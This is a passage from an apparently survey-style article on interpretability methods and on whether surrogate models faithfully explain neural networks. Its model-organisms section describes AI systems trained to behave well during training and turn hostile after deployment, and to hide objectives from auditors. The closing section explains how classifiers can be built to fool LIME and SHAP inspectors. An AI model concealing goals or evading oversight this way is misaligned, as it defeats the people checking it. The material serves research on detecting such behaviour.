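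The graphs also leave a good deal unexplained. For features in the text stream, other features supplied 84% of the input that the graph was meant to explain. For features in the image stream, they supplied 46%, and error terms supplied 30%.

Some findings from the graphs held up when the team changed features during generation. In these tests, a transcoder replaced only the layers that held those features, and the rest of the network ran as usual. In the graphs, the text stream's share of influence on image features fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. When the team suppressed features for "cat" in the text stream during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of pictures. The same change during the last two steps did not remove the cat in any of 36 attempts.

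Another test compared features chosen from the attribution graph with features chosen by a simpler method. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen either from the graph or because they tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. Across eight prompts of this type, suppressing the graph's choices produced the requested colour in 82% of pictures, compared with 77% for the simpler method, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to one human annotator, the graph's choices destroyed the object less often, in 14% of pictures compared with 22%. A vision-language model that labelled the same pictures found a smaller gap, which was not significant. The graph's choices had a clearer advantage on two other image generators, where only the vision-language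 model labelled the pictures. On this evidence, the graphs can identify features that matter in the original model, but much of that success may not depend on whether the graphs' connections are correct.

### Sparse networks tied to dense ones

Transcoders simplify a network's activations but leave the attention layers unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

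The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed each part of the model outside the circuit at that part's average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

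The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Removing the circuits found in this way, while leaving the rest of the network intact, severely damaged performance on their tasks. Gao and colleagues caution that ablating nodes by setting them to their average activity is an imperfect test. They think that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

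These findings are about sparse models, but most people want to understand dense ones. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model. One result carried over to dense models without any special connection between the two. A sparse model tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may be averaging too, although another mechanism that weakens with distance could fail in the same way.

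To connect a sparse model to a particular dense one, the team trained it together with a set of "bridges". There is one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's state into the sparse model's terms and a decoder that translates it back. The dense model already exists, and training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges to reduce four losses together:

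total loss = text prediction + state matching + KL(dense to sparse) + KL(sparse to dense)

The first term is the sparse model's ordinary loss on text. The second, the state-matching term, penalises errors in translating states between the two models in either direction. For the third term, the dense model runs up to some layer, its state is translated, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The term is the KL divergence between the resulting output and the dense model's own output. The last term does the same in reverse, with the sparse model running first and the dense model running the remaining layers.

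These hybrid runs can reveal errors that plain matching misses. A translated state may be close to the correct one on average yet lack a detail that later layers use, which makes the hybrid's output worse. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, a four-layer transformer has eight layers that can each be sparse or dense, which makes 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch once between sparse and dense layers.

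They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model in two cases. For the quotation-mark task, they picked out one number in the sparse model's residual stream, just before the last attention layer, that encoded the type of mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark and calculated how much this number would change if the mark were single. The bridge converted that difference into a change across the dense model's state. As they applied more of this change, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

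The other case used a second sparse model tied to the same dense one. In Python, a colon follows "while True", but a new line follows "return True". One activation, just before the last MLP layer, was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while". Gao and colleagues gave the models code ending in "return True" and moved this activation towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotation marks. They describe this weaker effect as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

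Some success was likely, because training had already rewarded the bridges for producing states that the dense model could use. The more informative result is that changing a single, readable number in the sparse model shifted the dense model's answer in the predicted direction. This supports the claim that the dense model represents what that number encodes and that its later layers use it. It doesn't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark with two neurons and copies it with one attention head, since the team changed one point in each network and looked only at the final output. The team also chose both numbers by hand and calls the work preliminary. It suggests next training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

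## The view that one network can stand in for another

Transcoders and bridges both require access to the original's activations, and fitting them to a leading model is expensive. Researchers who lack the access or the money often study a network that nobody has fitted to the original. They have two main reasons to hope that its mechanisms will carry over to the original. Separately trained networks may develop similar mechanisms, and researchers may deliberately train a network to show the behaviour they want to understand.

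### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Its argument starts from the widely accepted fact that the first layer of a network trained on natural photographs learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising if those recurred across networks too. And if two networks have the same features in several layers, the connections between those features may well be the same.

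One of their examples shows what a shared circuit would involve. The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Each receives positive input from simpler curve detectors at similar angles, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative input from detectors at opposing angles. Finding a curve-detecting neuron in another network would show that the two networks share a feature, but researchers would also have to find the same pattern of weights leading into that neuron to show that they share a circuit.

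Even showing that two networks share a feature is hard, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector will often respond to the same photographs. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found a few simple features that seemed to recur across several vision networks, but did not know whether these were typical. They suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

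*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For example, two programs might both multiply numbers by adding up partial products, but one starts with the units and the other with the leading digits. Someone who had studied one program would know to look for partial products in the other, but not when or where they would appear.

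Barez and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction between weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They conclude that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

### Why networks might converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They compare networks by which inputs each one treats as similar. A network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), and the similarity of two inputs is

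K(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂)

where the dot again stands for a sum of products. Suppose one network represents a husky as (1, 0) and a wolf as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The similarity is 0.8 in both networks, although no neuron in one behaves like a neuron in the other. So networks can converge in this sense while using different neurons, and possibly different steps to compute the numbers.

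Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence: many tasks, larger capacity and a bias towards simple solutions. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer work for all of them. If only one candidate in ten worked for any given task, and the tasks were unrelated, 1,000 candidates would shrink to 100 after one task and to one after three. This predicts that general-purpose networks will share features useful for many tasks. Networks built for narrow tasks, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may share little. The argument predicts less about circuits, because tasks reward correct outputs regardless of which circuit produces them.

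The argument from capacity rests on the assumption that one representation is best for a given kind of training. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so their features should resemble each other more than those of small networks do. This supports carrying a finding from one large model to another, but not from a small model to a large one. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that a network with a million weights might represent dogs quite differently from one with a billion. Extra capacity could even make circuits less alike, because a larger network has room for more ways of doing the same job.

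A bias towards simplicity could offset this. Some common training techniques penalise complicated solutions, and networks tend to learn simple ones even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that this bias grows stronger as networks get larger. It would lead networks to similar features, and it could also favour the same simple circuit over many others with identical outputs. But which solutions are simple may depend on a network's design, since a computation that takes one step in an attention layer might take several in a network without attention.

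*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified, mathematically solvable model of training in which most solutions with the lowest possible loss do not have matching representations. Networks in this model converge only because the usual training method, which adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, happens to be biased towards solutions that match. Two networks trained in different ways could therefore perform equally well but differ internally.

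Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under strict conditions, convergence extends to individual neurons. Their main interest is in comparing artificial networks with brains, but the theorems concern pairs of artificial networks with similar layered designs. They call two layers weakly aligned if a weighted sum of the neurons in one, plus a constant, reproduces each neuron in the other. In strongly aligned layers, each neuron in one matches a single neuron in the other, apart from its scale. They show that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then at the earlier of these layers

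share of neurons matched ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in that layer of the first network. A network of this design can solve the task only if the nonlinear rule makes a difference in at least m neurons of that layer, so m measures how hard the task is. If m is 80 and the layer has 100 neurons, at least 80% of them must match. If the layer has 1,000, the guarantee falls to 8%.

The proof uses the bend that the nonlinear rule creates in each neuron's response. If the second network mixed its neurons differently before applying the rule, its bends would fall in different places, and no later weighted sum could line them up. Another theorem shows that for minimal networks and hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the last layer forces alignment at all the earlier ones. This strengthens the case for shared circuits, because networks whose neurons match at every layer can differ little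 in how they compute. But the guarantee is strong only for networks with few more neurons than the task requires, and that minimum would be very hard to work out for a task as broad as predicting text.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, so explaining that behaviour should be simpler than fully explaining any one system. If networks share a mechanism, a small model might therefore be enough to find it. This reasoning works best for abilities that almost every network needs, such as detecting edges or following grammar. It helps much less with a behaviour such as concealing a goal, which one model may have and another may lack.

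### The case for model organisms

Researchers can study behaviour of that kind by training a model to show it. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued for doing this with AI systems that deceive their developers. One failure that concerned them is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues a different goal after deployment. A model that did this skilfully would also evade detection, so they proposed starting with models that researchers know to be deceptive because they designed them that way.

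In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a language model to tell users that the AI hates them. They label each input as training or deployment and let the model reason on a private scratchpad, which they remove before scoring its answers. They then train the model to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, using only inputs with the training label. Afterwards, they switch to the deployment label and see whether the hostile behaviour returns. The scratchpad may show whether the model was holding back that behaviour until deployment.

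Researchers can repeat an experiment like this while changing one condition at a time, such as how often they reward the wrong behaviour or how much the model knows about its own situation, which is impossible with a failure that appears once in a deployed product. The most worrying failures also require a combination of abilities, so they may not appear until models are capable enough to do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues preferred to produce these failures early, in weaker models that researchers would not release.

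The strength of the evidence from a model organism depends on how much researchers did to induce the behaviour. Training the behaviour in directly shows only that a model is capable of it. More realistic organisms develop the behaviour in a setting that makes it likely, or in ordinary training. If the behaviour appears despite training designed to prevent it, that is evidence that developers could run into the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues suggested starting with heavy intervention and gradually reducing it.

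They also acknowledged that misalignment in a model organism may have a different cause from misalignment in practice, so a fix that works on the organism might fail on the real case. They recommended inducing the same behaviour in several ways and looking for explanations that hold across all of them.

Later researchers have often chosen model organisms because they are easy to control. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, examines whether a family of training methods amplifies or suppresses bad behaviour. It uses small datasets to produce clear examples of four failures, including agreeing with users' false opinions and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Each failure has its own test prompts and definition of misbehaviour, so the effect of a training method is easy to measure.

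### A test for a tool or a specimen of a behaviour

Researchers use model organisms for two purposes that need different assumptions. One is to test interpretability tools. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what the behaviour is can find it with the tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game of this kind in which teams identified a model's hidden objective, partly by inspecting its features. The other purpose is to study the planted behaviour's mechanism in the hope of learning how the same behaviour works in a deployed model.

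Results from testing a tool on a model organism carry over to a deployed model if the behaviour is about as hard to find in both. Szablewski and colleagues argue that training must not make the behaviour unrealistically easy to read. Minder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a single narrow topic may do this.

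Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose three requirements for a realistic test. The organism should reliably show the behaviour when something triggers it. It should keep the knowledge and conversational ability of the model researchers made it from. On ordinary prompts, its written reasoning and activations should look like that model's. All 11 earlier studies they reviewed reported how often the organism showed the behaviour, but only one explicitly reported whether its written reasoning stayed natural, and only one whether its activations did.

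A model organism used as a specimen has to meet a different standard, because its mechanism must resemble the one ordinary training would produce. Suppose researchers train a model organism to give false answers whenever a prompt contains a certain word. The organism may detect the word and switch to false answers. A deployed model that learned to deceive because deception earned higher scores might instead track which claims its users can check. A tool that reveals when a model represents its own answer as false could work on both, so the organism might be a fair test of that tool. But an engineer who learned from the organism to remove the word detector would find no such detector in the deployed model.

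A model organism can also be a poor test of a detection tool even if its mechanism is realistic. Training might leave an unrelated trace, such as faint activity related to the topic of the training examples on every prompt, and a tool could score well by picking up that trace without detecting the mechanism. Its success would then be weak evidence that it works on deployed models. Failure would be more informative, since a tool that misses an easy case will probably miss harder ones, unless training damaged the organism in a way that made it harder to interpret.

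### From a small open model to a large closed one

Suppose researchers find a feature that makes a small open model agree with users' mistaken opinions, and they want to know whether a large closed model agrees for the same reason. The finding transfers only if both models show the same behaviour, acquired it from a similar cause, and produce it through a similar internal mechanism.

Outsiders can check the behaviour by giving both models the same prompts, but they need to vary the prompts enough to tell similar behaviours apart. The small model might agree with a user's wrong opinion because it can't answer the question correctly, while the large one might agree even though it can. A test with only difficult questions could miss this difference. Asking both models the same questions without the user's opinion would help to reveal it.

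The cause is harder to check, because companies often keep the details of training private. One model may have learned to agree because human raters preferred agreeable answers, and another because researchers trained it on examples of agreement. If the causes differ, a change to training that fixes the problem in the small model may have no effect on the large one.

Two models can show the same behaviour, with the same cause, and still compute it differently. After learning from similar text, both might answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt, but one might go directly from Dallas to Austin while the other first identifies Texas. Outsiders cannot see which route a closed model takes, so they have to rely on universality, the idea that different networks learn similar mechanisms. The capacity argument gives them little reason to expect a small model to match a large one.

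A small model that matches the large model's behaviour is enough to predict when the large model will agree with a user, but monitoring a particular feature inside the large model also requires the internal form to match. If only weak universality holds, researchers can use the small model to learn what kind of feature to look for, but someone with access to the large model will still have to find it.

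## The view that the original should be studied directly

Someone with that access could also skip the small model and look inside the large one directly. The first argument for doing so is an older one against using surrogates as explanations at all.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that influence bail, parole and medical treatment. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If an explanation matched the original on every input, people could use it instead of the original. So if they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Users don't know which ones, so they can't rely on the explanation in any particular case. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time,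 and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the original.

The first premise holds for models that are too complicated for anyone to follow. But Rudin also counts proprietary models as black boxes, and some of those may be simple. For example, Rudin thinks people could read COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, if its owner published it. An outsider's surrogate could in principle match such a model exactly, and would still be useful while the original stayed secret.

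The step from "wrong on some inputs" to "unreliable on all of them" is weaker. Suppose a surrogate for the long-multiplication program also uses long multiplication, but has the wrong value for 3 × 7. It gets 23 × 47 wrong but 24 × 58 right, and by the right steps. Its errors on some inputs make its account of the others less certain, but not false, though users can check individual cases against the original, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest.

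That check covers only the output, and Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS and found that their model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. They claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

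A surrogate can match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior arrests, and 90% of defendants from one district have more than three, compared with 10% from another district of the same size. A surrogate that looks only at the district will match 90% of the model's predictions. Its account of the model is false even when the predictions match, because moving a defendant from one district to the other would change the surrogate's prediction but not the model's. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

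### Building a readable model instead

Rudin's remedy is to build a readable model in the first place. CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop, searches for a short list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. These rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors.

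Rudin expects readable models to exist for many problems because a finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate but work differently, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but also a reason not to treat it as a guide to an existing network, since the two may fit the same data by different mechanisms. For example, the three CORELS rules don't show how COMPAS works.

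Her remedy therefore replaces a network instead of explaining it, and for language models a good replacement doesn't yet exist. The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained are the closest attempt, but they are too inefficient to compete with leading models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further with these models by trying to explain single weights without first choosing a behaviour to study. Because it uses the weights exactly as training left them, it avoids the question of whether learned components reflect the model's own computation or the procedure that produced them. Ordinary networks also have neurons and weights, and some researchers now argue for studying those directly.

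### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons were among the first things researchers studied. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most researchers later switched from neurons to learned features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that two choices in earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are. One was to measure an MLP layer at its output, after the second table of weights has mixed the neurons. They instead measured the neurons just before this mixing, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This separation may lead training to keep different signals in different neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

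The other change was a better way to score how much each neuron matters. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The team paired each sentence with a version in which the subject changes between singular and plural, and gave each neuron a score:

score = (activity on the sentence − activity on its pair) × slope

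The slope is how much one more unit of activity would raise the model's preference for the correct verb. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "have", the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The method, called RelP, calculates all the slopes in one pass by freezing the attention patterns, the scaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear rule at their values for that sentence.

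Arora and colleagues picked the highest-scoring neurons using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs in the original network, with nothing frozen. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when all the others were fixed at their average activity. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of that preference. The attention layers kept running in both tests, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

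Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had about the same size and accuracy as circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues didn't run this test on transcoders, so their results don't show whether neurons or transcoders give smaller or more accurate circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has since compared pruned neurons with transcoders directly.

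The list of connections between neurons was much longer than the list of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. That is too many for a person to read, so the result is better evidence of where the computation happens than of what its steps are.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced with a cross-layer transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the team chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital, which matched the earlier categories. The team chose the 23 by hand and already knew the earlier result, which weakens the match as evidence.

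Their tests on the original network are more convincing. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The team also tried 50 questions of this type, and in most of them, changing the activity of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Rewriting the original's weights

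A neuron in an ordinary network usually has thousands of connections, which makes its role hard to follow even when researchers know that it matters. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to find units with far fewer connections by rewriting the original network's weights. They hope to avoid training a separate replacement, which may differ from the model it is supposed to explain.

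The method takes one table of weights, W, and looks for two tables whose product is close to it:

W ≈ A × B

Most of the entries in A and B are zero. The two tables meet at a new set of units. If h is the list of inputs, unit i has the activity

z(i) = h · (column i of A)

and the units together produce

output ≈ Σ z(i) × (row i of B)

If three inputs each connect to the same three outputs with a weight of 2, there are nine connections. One new unit could replace these with six by adding up the inputs and writing twice the total to each output. Real weights are rarely this regular, so the method must allow some error. It minimises the average squared difference between hW and hAB over activations from a sample of text, with a cap on the number of nonzero entries. A variant fits only the weights, without using text.

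Yan and colleagues tested the method by replacing one MLP weight matrix in each of several models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. They compared it with transcoders trained to imitate the same matrix, choosing versions that left the model with almost the same loss. In GPT-2 small, the decomposition reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while the transcoder needed about a million. On four tasks, including choosing the right pronoun for a name, the decomposition's circuits preserved the behaviour with far fewer connections than the transcoder's, and ablating fewer connections was enough to damage it.

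Part of this advantage comes from counting connections, because a transcoder feature normally connects to every input and output. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits generally also had fewer units. But transcoders are usually used to imitate a whole MLP layer rather than a single table.

The method brings the object of study closer to the original, but some difference remains. When A and B together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, their product differed from W by 37% of W's overall size if they were fitted to weights alone. The version fitted to activations differed by 42%, although it predicted text better. An exact factorisation is possible, but its units connect to nearly everything, and in GPT-2 small it needed larger circuits for the same tasks.

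The errors also build up across layers. When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small, the model's loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries on ordinary text, which reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. They did not train the model to match GPT-2, so it may have become less like GPT-2 even as its loss fell.

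Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly intervene on an approximate replacement, and that different settings could produce different units. In one test they did edit the original, using the inputs that one unit reads to make GPT-2 more likely to follow "The opposite of up is" with "down" than with "left". The preference shifted as intended, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. Since the team designed the edit to favour "down", the test mainly shows that the unit is selective about when it becomes active, not that GPT-2 uses it to find opposites.

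### Objections to working with neurons and weights

Supporters of learned features reply that single neurons are hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues traced addition problems, they found a neuron whose influence depended strongly on whether the sum ended in 7. Its automatically generated description mentioned years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of US presidents. A researcher relying on that description would probably not guess that the neuron helps with addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are about as easy to interpret as those for a transcoder feature, but that neurons are noticeably harder to interpret than features when weaker activations are included. A name based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore describe only part of what it does.

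Tracing circuits through neurons also simplifies the network. RelP calculates its scores on a partly frozen version of the network, which Arora and colleagues themselves call a replacement model. Like attribution graphs, it takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

Keeping only the most active neurons changes the network too. Ameisen and colleagues found that the remaining neurons reproduced the original less well than transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, until they trained a linear correction to the pruned layer's output. With the correction, the remaining neurons matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, but the correction is itself a trained component.

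These simplifications do less harm when researchers use them only to choose what to test. If RelP had picked the wrong neurons, holding those neurons fixed in the original network would have had little effect on verb agreement, and the team would have seen the failure. Researchers who start from a transcoder can also test the original, but they first have to translate a feature into a change in the original network's activations.

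None of this helps outsiders studying a closed model. Rudin responds by suggesting two possible regulations. One would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either regulation could work for predicting rearrest, where a model made of three short rules predicts about as well as COMPAS, but they would do little for someone studying a leading closed language model, because no readable model performs as well. That person has to rely on the developer's analysis or use a surrogate.

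## Does matching the outputs fix the mechanism?

An outsider who has to rely on a surrogate usually starts by checking its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original network. High fidelity can mean very little. Suppose a bank's network rejects 95% of loan applications. A surrogate that rejects every application has 95% fidelity without using any information about the applicants. Even a surrogate with 97% fidelity could reject three in five of the applications the network approves, because approvals make up only 5% of the total.

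Two models may also agree simply because both are good at the task. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained networks that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test cases. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Neither of the first two was trained to copy the third, so the second's higher agreement with it doesn't make it a better copy.

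Stanton and colleagues distil another student in the same way from a different teacher, then use its rate of agreement with the first teacher as a baseline. Only agreement above this baseline shows that a student has copied its own teacher in particular. In their tests on photographs, students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

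### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Agreement well above such a baseline still holds only for the kind of inputs tested. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) examined other inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, such as the curly bracket in "([]{". The team scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners.

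The trained models seemed to work much like an existing human-written algorithm for this task. The first attention layer helps determine how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the right opening bracket by matching queries with keys. A query is a list of numbers that encodes what a position should attend to, and a key is a list that encodes what a position contains. Each position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query.

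In these models, each key and query had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 training strings to simplify the second layer's keys and queries in two ways. Projection keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. Clustering sorts them into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with different bracket types. On new patterns, the original still closed nearly every bracket correctly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering led to a similar gap. Anyone relying on either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles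 new patterns.

This is probably because the simplified keys and queries kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. If a model needs the last opening bracket at depth 3 but can only tell odd depths from even ones, it will succeed unless there is a more recent opening bracket at another odd depth, such as 5. The broad account that the model matches brackets by depth still holds, but four dimensions are not enough to explain how it does so.

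A third simplification produced the opposite error. The team left the keys and queries unchanged and made each position give all its attention to the single best match. This model was faithful to the original on both familiar and new structures, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gave most of its attention to the correct bracket but enough to others to make its answer wrong, and the simplification removed this weakness. More varied data would not have prevented this error, because the team had not fitted this simplification to data.

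Friedman and colleagues then trained larger, four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time by projection and measured agreement with the original model only on characters it had predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen. Agreement was no lower on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code often indicates which bracket comes next.

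The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it. The models were small, and the team simplified only one head at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger.

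Two networks can also learn different methods that give similar results on the training data. In one hobby experiment, two tiny transformers without MLP layers learned to continue sequences of 24 letters in which a random block of six letters appears four times. One had a single layer, modified so that each key could include information about the previous letter. The other had two ordinary layers. Their average test losses were similar, at 1.24 for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer model.

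The weights and attention patterns suggested that the one-layer model mainly copies the letter five places before the current one, which is always correct once the block has started to repeat. The two-layer model seemed to rule out the last four to six letters and copy the first occurrence of the letter that should come next, but this account is more tentative.

These methods lead to different predictions for a sequence that starts with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. Copying from five places back gives ABCDEF again, while ruling out recent letters favours a return to XYZRST. The experimenter tested both continuations:

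| Continuation | Loss of one-layer model | Loss of two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| XYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The one-layer model only slightly preferred ABCDEF, but the two-layer model assigned it an extremely low probability. Both models avoided repeating a letter immediately, and each model's loss rose to 2.31 on sequences with doubled letters, such as AABBCC.

Similar average losses are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than high fidelity is, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to find an input that reveals a difference between models. The experimenter chose XYZRSTABCDEF after working out how each model operated, and testing on ordinary sequences would not have led to it.

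### Surrogates that mislead by design

A company that wants to hide how its model works can take advantage of the same dependence on inputs. LIME is vulnerable because many of the altered copies to which it fits its simple model look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise such copies and built it into a classifier e:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data

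e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the discriminatory model the company wants to use, and ψ is a harmless model it wants an inspector to see.

In one test, Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their f labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. On defendants held back for testing, the combined classifier made the same decisions as f every time, yet LIME always ranked the invented feature first. In one example, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0. A version aimed at Kernel SHAP was less successful, moving race out of first place for 84% of defendants and matching f's decisions for 91%.

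LIME was in effect modeling ψ, which produced the answers for most of the altered copies. An inspector could probably expose this trick by comparing LIME's simple model with the classifier's decisions on other real defendants.

That check would not help if the company supplied a surrogate that really did match its model on real cases. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show how a company could find a surrogate that also makes the model look fairer than it is. They adapted the rule-list algorithm CORELS to minimise

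(1 − β) × share of cases where the rules and the model disagree + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and β sets how much it counts. The algorithm produces many rule lists, and the company can choose the most convenient one.

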